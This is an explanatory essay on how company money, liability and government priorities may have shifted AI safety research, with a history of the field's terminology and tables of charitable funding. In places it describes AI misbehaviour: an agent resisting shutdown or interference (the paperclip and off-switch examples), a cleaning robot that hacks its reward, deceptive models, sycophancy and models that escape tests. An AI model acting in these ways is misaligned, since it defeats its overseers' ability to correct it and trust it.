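# How commercial incentives have shaped AI safety research

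## AI safety research and how the meaning of its name changed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Its first researchers mainly worried that a future machine, more capable than people at almost everything, would escape human control and cause human extinction. The term now also covers work on chatbots that give dangerous advice, image generators that produce stereotypes and software that helps criminals commit fraud. Many people think company money and fear of lawsuits have shifted the field from its original concern towards protecting products. Whether they are right depends partly on what "AI safety" meant at different times and who changed its meaning.

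### Four kinds of research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. Researchers who study existential risk from AI ask, for example, whether machines with different goals would all have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system has the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system could make more by turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who interfered, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

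Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. One question in alignment is whether a designer can build a machine that accepts being turned off. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this in 2015 for a system that acts to maximise a numerical score. Burden et al. explain that a low score for shutdown gives the system a reason to resist the off button, and a high score gives it a reason to make its overseers press it. A designer can also tune the score so that the system is indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run, but the system then takes large risks and forces a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

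AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. A typical question is whether a bank's loan approval software treats all groups of applicants fairly. Product safety is work to stop a deployed AI product from harming users or embarrassing its maker. One question is how to keep a chatbot within its restrictions when users keep finding new wordings that get around them.

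These kinds of work overlap. A method that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a biological weapon protects the company's reputation and may also prevent mass deaths.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Concern about advanced AI predates the field of AI safety. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Organised work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI, and only later to study the dangers of one. Yudkowsky called his goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought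 the arguments to a wide readership.

The field was small and funded largely by donations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders and records close ties to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to surpass the limits of human biology. Outsiders did not always take the field seriously, and some insiders blamed its vocabulary. In the online discussion *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, one participant, who was talking to parts of the UK government about the risks, called the term "something of an albatross around our necks". Another went through the alternatives, found that "beneficial AGI" also sounded more like a circle of cranks than a branch of engineering, and settled on "AGI safety" as the least bad option. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human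 can.

Around 2015, "AI safety" became the common name for the field. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on existential risk and was a founding research director at the UK government's AI institute, sees the choice of name as an attempt to gain legitimacy. He thinks people worried about extinction sought that legitimacy by broadening their subject to include ordinary problems, such as self-driving cars that crash.

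Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which became a standard reference. The paper defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of real AI systems. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision (reward hacking). It has to throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, although it can only occasionally ask who owns what (scalable oversight). It must not use trial and error to learn that mops are dangerous near electrical outlets (safe exploration). Habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

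These problems can arise without a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that public discussion had focused on "extreme scenarios", citing Bostrom's book as the source, but set those scenarios aside because they could lead to imprecise speculation. That reason is scientific, whereas Krueger's explanation is about reputation. Both could be true, and the complaints about "Friendly AI" are some evidence for Krueger's. The researchers still expected the same problems to become more important as AI grew more capable. The robot that blinds itself fails in the same way as the paperclip maximiser, by doing exactly what its designer specified rather than what the designer wanted. The paper left open the harder question of whether a remedy that works on the robot would also work on a machine able to outwit its overseers.

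The new framing was easy to apply to systems already in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three problems from what it called a commonly cited taxonomy and matched each with a real-world case.

### What the companies were founded for

The 2016 paper had six authors. Three worked at Google Brain, a research group inside Google, one worked at OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. So companies already employed safety researchers. But the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were very different organisations then, and three of the most prominent were founded partly because of concern about large-scale risk from AI.

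Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to TIME, its official mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. Concern about the risks of AGI came more from Legg than from this mission. He made a point of discussing those risks with job applicants, and he went on to lead the company's technical work on AGI safety. In 2011 he had called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" among technologies that could wipe out humanity, as NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported when Google bought the company.

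OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and they promised research free of any need for financial return (OpenAI, 2015). They originally wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". The earlier wording appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a same-day reprint for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted it.

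Dario Amodei, the first-named author of the 2016 paper, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well".

DeepMind and Anthropic were for-profit companies from the start, and only OpenAI had to change its form. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million and agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so in 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Sales of access to language models then grew quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September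 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* covers OpenAI's revenue for the same period.

By the middle of 2016, people who feared extinction, and colleagues who worked alongside them, had stretched "AI safety" to cover ordinary machine failures. OpenAI was then six months old, and Anthropic did not exist. OpenAI (2019) still described a staff of about 100 who were developing technology and "not commercial products". Most of the commercial money arrived after the term had broadened, so the later revenue cannot have caused that first broadening. The fact that "AI safety" now means more than preventing extinction therefore does not by itself show that money redirected the research. Employers may still have had some influence, since Google was already paying half the people who wrote the best-known example of the broader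 usage.

### "Alignment" and "AI existential safety"

Because "AI safety" was a broad term, people who had used it to mean preventing extinction adopted narrower ones. "Alignment" came into use at about the same time as "AI safety". Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented the term for the hard technical problem at the centre of existential safety, which is how to make an AI system share your aims so fully that you can hand tasks over to it and trust it not to act against you. Krueger observed in a doctoral thesis that by 2021 "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk.

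The meaning of "alignment" then changed too. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which came out in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. It did not follow instructions, so a user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of fruits with their translations, stop after "apple", and let the model continue the pattern. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use. The most important was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem now met it every day. But as Krueger tells it, many of them came to use the word to mean getting language models to do what we want. This is different from getting them to *want* to do what we want, because a model can fail at a task for lack of skill or behave well for reasons that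 will not last.

The usefulness of a product helped to shift the meaning of "alignment", unlike that of "AI safety" in 2016. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), an introduction written for a course on the subject, shows how far the meaning had moved. It defines alignment as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend, and one of its examples of failure is an image generator whose pictures reinforce stereotypes or are unrealistically diverse. The older sense also survived. A commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, complained that alignment research tends to focus on hypothetical future systems and miss the harm that present ones do.

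"AI existential safety" was a second attempt at a precise label. Krueger and Andrew Critch used "human existential safety" in the title of a 2020 research agenda, and Burden et al. define the field as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Krueger, who helped create the term, says it was meant to guard against the dilution of "AI safety". The term is precise, but few people outside the field use it.

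### The surge of 2023 and the argument over breadth

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, brought AI safety to public attention. *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb's Stanford teaching material, quotes a March 2023 open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, shortened their forecasts for human-level AI to between five and 20 years. In November the UK government set up an AI safety institute, and the United States created its own. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the UK institute the world's first with public backing.

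The term's meaning widened a second time as the field gained attention. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) found that the term covered everything from extinction to algorithmic bias. The US institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Yudkowsky objected that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks' AI systems make fair loans need different names, because different problems call for different thinking. Yudkowsky also offered a guess that bias researchers were stretching the term to end work on preventing extinction.

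Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed that history. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safety broadly, and that the UK institute was the one narrowing it.

The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits neither version well. It extended safety beyond extinction, but it listed privacy, fairness and security as separate subjects, which it supported but did not discuss. So it was people worried about extinction who broadened the term to include robot accidents and car crashes. It was mostly governments, companies and advocates with other concerns who later put biased lending and consumer privacy under the same official heading. Whoever broadened the term, Yudkowsky is right that a budget or staff count for "AI safety" is hard to interpret without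 knowing which problems it covers.

### "Safety" leaves the institutes' names

Two governments then dropped the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. It also introduced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for public services and economic growth.

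It is less clear how much changed beyond the name. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. A ministerial statement ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, still included the original worry: the government had to consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

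The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it, although much of the center's remit concerns national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's main point of contact in the federal government and told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, nonetheless welcomed the decision as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is fair for testing related to weapons and cyberattacks. But the list of examples omits the danger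 with which the field began, an AI system escaping human control, which is hard to count as demonstrable because it has not yet happened.

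## What the claim of redirection says, and what would count against it

A new name for an institute does not show that anyone's research changed, still less that money changed it. The claim of redirection is about the research itself, and it has five premises:

1. Companies control much of the money, computing power, data and jobs that AI safety research depends on.
2. Companies favour topics that pay.
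3. Legal exposure, the risk of lawsuits and penalties, raises the return on work that limits liability or meets regulations.
4. The research agenda therefore moved away from existential risk.
5. The move leaves serious risks neglected.

The argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in the fourth premise. Someone can accept that companies are rich, self-interested and afraid of courts, and still think the agenda changed for other reasons or hardly changed. They can also accept that it changed but doubt that anybody is worse off.

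### Who argues for each premise

Few people dispute that companies control much of what safety research needs. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Access to data may matter as much as money. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. They point out that only the companies can see what users ask and how deployed models fail. The premise would be weaker if outsiders could do most safety work without a company's money, models or records. Some clearly can, since the universities produced 795 of those papers and the companies 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and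 Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

Some of the harshest criticism of companies for favouring profitable work comes from people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises engineers never to join a frontier developer, describes alignment research there as "subject to intense pressure to serve the short-term needs of the business". Strauss and colleagues, who worry about products already on sale, also find research priorities "increasingly shaped by business incentives". The influence may extend to researchers outside industry. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry's incentives can affect which answers lead to grants, awards and tenure.

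A profitable research topic can still be a safety topic, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which firms buy access to a language model and build products on it. Safety failures cost those firms money, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among the firms generally raises spending on safety. In such a market, the profit motive leads to safety work, but only the kinds that customers will pay for.

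Most people who argue that legal exposure changes what companies do think this is a good thing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and test for them before release. An article on the legal site Lawfare makes a similar case for tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found that staff often cite current or expected regulation to get funding for responsible-AI work. Critics who believe in redirection can use the same reasoning to argue that legal pressure draws money towards whatever a court or regulator might ask about, and little towards preventing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

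There is already evidence against a simple version of this premise, that legal exposure reliably increases published research. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, copyright and hallucination (a model's confident falsehoods), although lawsuits had begun over several of them. If the premise were true, the share should have been higher. Companies may do such work without publishing it, because a plaintiff could use a paper on a product's dangers against them.

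The main account of a change of agenda comes from Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) "lost most of its meaning". He describes a new subfield at Anthropic and OpenAI that "we might charitably call 'product safety'", or less charitably "brand safety". At OpenAI it began with attempts to stop early users of the language model GPT-2 from generating pornography. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

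Critics outside the field often describe the opposite shift. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of AI research and harm to Black people, argues that political attention moved from present harms "toward threats framed as 'existential risks'". Strauss and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their abstract that "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns" had together displaced research on deployed systems. On that account, money and the fear of extinction both draw research away from deployed systems, which contradicts the fourth premise.

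The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Silva finds that the companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Yet only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 were mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability evaluations, deceptive models or methods for controlling untrustworthy models. That figure also needs care, because it leaves out 761 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Even the essay arguing that engineers should stay away from the companies counts interpretability among the companies' useful work.

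The critics also disagree about which risks the change neglects. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected three topics to progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities funded them. These were model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it), the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that when reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, existential safety was the weakest category. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, so it sets a high standard on this point. Strauss and colleagues are more troubled by addictive features and bad medical information, and Silva by racial discrimination.

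The last premise is false if someone else is studying the neglected risks, or if the commercial work reduces them anyway. It can also be true for some risks and not others.

None of these critics argues for the whole chain. Ngo pays little attention to lawsuits, and much of his complaint is about how researchers influenced the companies rather than the reverse. He says people who called themselves alignment researchers helped build the products that brought in the money.

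### Redirection and the things that resemble it

Redirection happens when incentives change what researchers study, whereas growth adds new work alongside the old. The two are easy to confuse when the evidence is a topic's share of papers.

A hypothetical field might publish 40 papers in its first year, 20 of them on the theory of rational agents, and 1,000 papers ten years later, 50 of them on that theory. The theory's share would have fallen from 50% to 5%, even though the field was publishing 2.5 times as many papers on it. All of the original theorists might still be working on the same problems.

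Now suppose that each of the first 20 theory papers had a different author, and that ten of those authors left for AI companies and now write about chatbot filters. Newcomers wrote enough theory to bring the total back up to 50. The counts and shares are the same as before, but company jobs have redirected half the original theorists. Some of the people who wrote the other 950 papers might also have chosen theory if nobody had offered them a salary to do something else. To find redirection, one has to follow people's careers or compare similar researchers with and without company money.

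In Silva's data, AI safety overtook AI ethics as a research subject without displacing it. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and held steady at 5% to 7% of all papers.

Redirection can also happen without anyone changing their mind. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Their careers prosper, and the field shifts towards their questions. Coca-Cola, for example, funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. That research could be sound and still distract from the role of sugar.

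Wentworth tells a similar story about an imaginary chief executive called Sam, who consults two safety thinkers. One thinker's theory implies that a race to build AGI is incompatible with safety. The other's theory is compatible with a race "if you squint just right", and the company adopts a version of it as policy.

Relabelling means giving the same work a new name. Krueger, in *Alignment and safety part one*, quotes a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. A new label can also attract people to the work. Ngo remembers a senior colleague at OpenAI arguing that WebGPT, a project that let a language model browse the internet, was alignment research because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project,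 which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Calling a browsing tool "alignment" was relabelling, and it was also redirection if the name drew people away from other safety problems.

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage. In a popular story about AI, companies do this by exaggerating the danger so that governments will let only a few large firms build AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes this story in order to reject it. Capture changes the law but may not affect research. It redirects research only if the captured rules reward some topics over others, for example by requiring a test that the largest companies already run.

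Ethics-washing is publicity for work on ethics that does little to change how a company behaves. The equivalent for safety is called safetywashing. The research behind the publicity can be genuine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention cigarette filters and plastic recycling, partial remedies whose effects industry oversold. Detecting this kind of publicity requires checking whether the company's products changed, not just counting papers.

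### Four hard cases

A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is product safety work, may also be compliance work, and reduces a catastrophic risk. It does nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. If a team gives up work on loss of control to build the filter, the agenda has moved from existential risk towards catastrophic risk, which is a much smaller loss than a move to brand protection.

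The filter also doesn't fit well with the idea that companies do only what customers pay for, because most victims of a biological weapon would not be customers. The legal research group LawAI argues that companies underinvest in protecting such third parties, who cannot take their business elsewhere, unless law or policy makes them invest more. So when a company builds a good filter before any law requires it, that is some evidence against a narrow reading of the second premise, though fear for its reputation could also explain the filter. Ngo recalls that most alignment researchers at OpenAI saw product guardrails as a step towards guardrails against existential risk, and if they were right, the filter continues the old agenda.

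Suppose next that a family sues a developer over a suicide, and the developer starts research on why its chatbot flatters people and agrees with them. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including a father's suit against Google over the death of his son. Liability would motivate the research, but flattery is an alignment problem. A model trained on people's approval learns to win approval, much as the cleaning robot of 2016 might blind itself. Strauss and colleagues list flattery, or "sycophancy", among the side effects that alignment research overlooked. A lawsuit could therefore push a company back towards one of the field's older questions. This would be growth if the developer hired new staff for the research, and redirection if it reassigned people who were studying deceptive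 models.

A discrimination audit is a simpler case. Suppose the law requires employers to check whether software that ranks job applicants treats groups fairly, and a vendor pays for the check. The audit is compliance work on a question from AI ethics. The money was never going to fund research on extinction, so nothing has been redirected unless the auditors would otherwise have done such research. Silva's definitions class the audit as ethics. An official who includes bias under "AI safety" would count it as growth in safety research, and a critic might then cite the official's figures to show that existential risk's share of that research had fallen.

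"Agent foundations", the pure theory of how an ideal rational agent would form beliefs and make choices, looks like the best test. It improves no product, no plaintiff asks for it and no regulator requires it, so if incentives shape the agenda, the losses should appear here. Silva counts 37 such papers among the 2,182. But the theory also makes little use of language models and takes a long time to produce anything a funder could measure, so several other explanations would also predict its small share.

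### Other causes of the same change

The most obvious rival explanation is the arrival of large language models. When researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, they had to work with theory or toy systems. Anthropic's first paper, which Ngo quotes, said the old excuse for not tackling alignment directly was that "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". AI research as a whole also shifted towards large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that papers on them at five major conferences rose from almost none to about 1,296 in 2025, more than any other topic had reached in a single year.

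If the new models caused the shift in research, researchers who take no company money should have changed topics about as much as those who do, and unprofitable experiments that need a language model should have flourished too. If commercial incentives caused it, the shift should be strongest among researchers with the closest financial ties to companies, and experiments without commercial use should lag. Model organisms are a good test case for the two explanations. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on them among 80 safety papers that the three leading companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. This supports the incentive explanation, but one topic over 31 months is weak evidence.

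The two explanations also overlap. Ngo describes alignment researchers at OpenAI who wanted larger models partly to have something worth aligning. Commercial laboratories built the models that then changed research across the field, so some of the effect attributed to new technology is indirectly an effect of money.

Funders' preference for measurable results is a second rival explanation, which Wentworth illustrates with two invented beginners. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Repeated across a field, this process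 fills it with people like Bob, even without commercial incentives.

This explanation predicts that charities will drift in the same way as companies, and that hard-to-measure problems will lose researchers even when a solution would be worth a lot of money. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics fits it well, but commercial pressure to work quickly would also favor such metrics. One reader objected in a review under Wentworth's essay that much of this supposed streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". If the reader is right, the agenda moved for a good reason, which also weakens the charge of neglect.

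A third possibility is that governments' interest in security changed the agenda. When Britain renamed its institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Security usually implies an attacker, whereas safety covers accidents too. If research follows governments, it should move away from accidents and towards weapons and hacking when priorities change among ministers and at summits. Public institutes with nothing to sell should shift as much as companies do. Liability, by contrast, should increase work on self-harm, discrimination and copyright, because people sue over them.

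Companies may have influenced this cause too. A 2025 statement by the G7 group of rich democracies shifted focus from AI's risks to its benefits, and another Lawfare article lists industry pressure among the reasons, along with the Trump administration's influence and competition between states.

A study of social media research suggests how to separate these causes. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found ties to industry in 49% of the papers it examined. If companies had no favourite topics, the proportion should be roughly the same for each topic. But ties were unusually common in work on people who share misinformation and rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The study does not call this proof of redirection, and another explanation is possible, since research on what users share may need more of the companies' data. A comparable test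 for AI safety would also need to compare the topics chosen by researchers with and without company ties, before and after language models arrived. If both groups shifted in the same way, the models or the funders would be the more likely cause, but a larger shift towards profitable topics among researchers with ties would make the case for incentives much stronger.

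## Who pays for safety research and what the money supports

Many funders besides the companies pay for safety research. Without them, researchers with and without company ties could not be compared. Charitable donors gave roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, governments run grant programmes, and investors back start-ups that sell safety tools. The first premise, that companies control much of what the field depends on, is therefore weakest for grants and stronger for computing power, access to models and jobs.

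### Charitable money

The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests |
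|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Catastrophic risks, including technical safety, security and training |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors, plus its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
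| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Projects chosen by invited evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly individuals and new projects |

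The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion, but the second total is much less reliable. Coefficient's $1 billion is its planned spending on catastrophic risks of every kind. By the autumn its public database showed $287 million for the year, but left out some large grants, such as $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is Manifund's own estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down.

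Some money is also counted twice. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and also put money into Lightcone Commons. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which makes its own grants. Manifund thinks these overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

Even one funder's total for one year depends on what is counted. Coefficient's published AI grants for 2025 come to $324 million, or $409 million with a second fund for general catastrophic risks. Coefficient said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, put technical safety alone at over $140 million, up from $40 million in 2024. All four figures can be right, but Hazell's is the closest to what Coefficient spends on research, since the larger totals also include spending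 on courses, events and policy work.

Charities can pay for work that has no customers. Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of the field who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on making AI systems accept correction and shutdown, which Soares and colleagues studied in 2015. Its first round gave a tiny $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, although larger funders may support the same work under other headings.

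Charitable money is also concentrated, with Coefficient giving 72% of the 2025 total. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about philanthropy and careers, pointed out that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had stopped funding several kinds of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), one of the oldest groups devoted to preventing extinction, was among the organisations affected. It lost access to the field's biggest donor because of a charity's decision, so companies may not be the only cause of the decline in such work.

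### Governments and investors

Public money can be hard to separate from company money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as charities, but nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, two government science agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and reliability.

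In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The stated value is far larger than the Alignment Project's funding, but the donation is useful only for research that needs a lot of computing. Someone working on the theory of rational agents would gain almost nothing from it. A gift like this can change what a field studies even if the donor never expresses a view on the research.

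Many safety organisations mix all these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes one example, at a non-profit research group. The money came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund that the frontier developers' industry body supports. FAR.AI planned to use it to study deceptive models and develop ways to check developers' safety claims. Company money can therefore help fund people who check companies. The announcement gives only the total, so the companies' share might be small. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to its funders' totals would count the same money twice.

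Some company grants have conditions that protect the donor's business. Mercor, which supplies human experts to help train AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Small start-ups can apply only if they "do not sell AI training data", which rules out Mercor's competitors. The fund's research topics are still close to the field's original concerns, and include misalignment, models that break out of test environments and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

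Investors pay for safety research when they think somebody will buy the result. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, a frontier developer. In November 2026 OpenAI, another frontier developer, chose Goodfire as one of four outside groups to assess its safety work. The $50 million isn't comparable to a research grant of the same size, because it also has to pay for sales and product development and the investors expect a return.

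Charities have begun to invest too. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to invest in several AI and biosecurity companies. By default, Coefficient will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Coefficient evidently thinks that owning shares could influence a funder, or at least appear to.

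Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes a "trust gap" for independent safety groups, partly because companies and researchers share investors and funders. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. That is about $1.4 trillion a year, or about 750 times the highest estimate of charitable safety funding in 2026. The comparison shows how easily companies could outbid charities for people and chips, though not how much of the $7 trillion will go to safety.

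### Company money in published papers

Companies directly fund a fairly small share of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and counted a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. The share of industry-funded papers rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

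This method misses a lot because researchers sometimes forget to mention a funder, and free access to a model or a computing cluster may not count as funding. A paper by a company's own staff may not acknowledge a grant. The study cites earlier work, which found that 59% of papers on ethics and social effects in top AI journals had at least one author with a financial tie of any kind to a large technology company. The gap between 9% and 59% comes partly from the different subject and partly from the much broader definition.

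The data cover AI research in general and do not separate out safety. They end in 2022, before the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT, and they leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not include it. The fall after 2020 could also mean that companies began publishing reports on their own websites instead.

Papers with company funding are cited more often, with a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The study also found that by 2021, company-funded papers made up a larger share of AI researchers' citations than of the papers themselves.

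This doesn't show that the funding caused the citations. Companies publish software tools that thousands of later papers cite, and they may pick researchers who are already well known. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. The study reports this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the standard calculation squares the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

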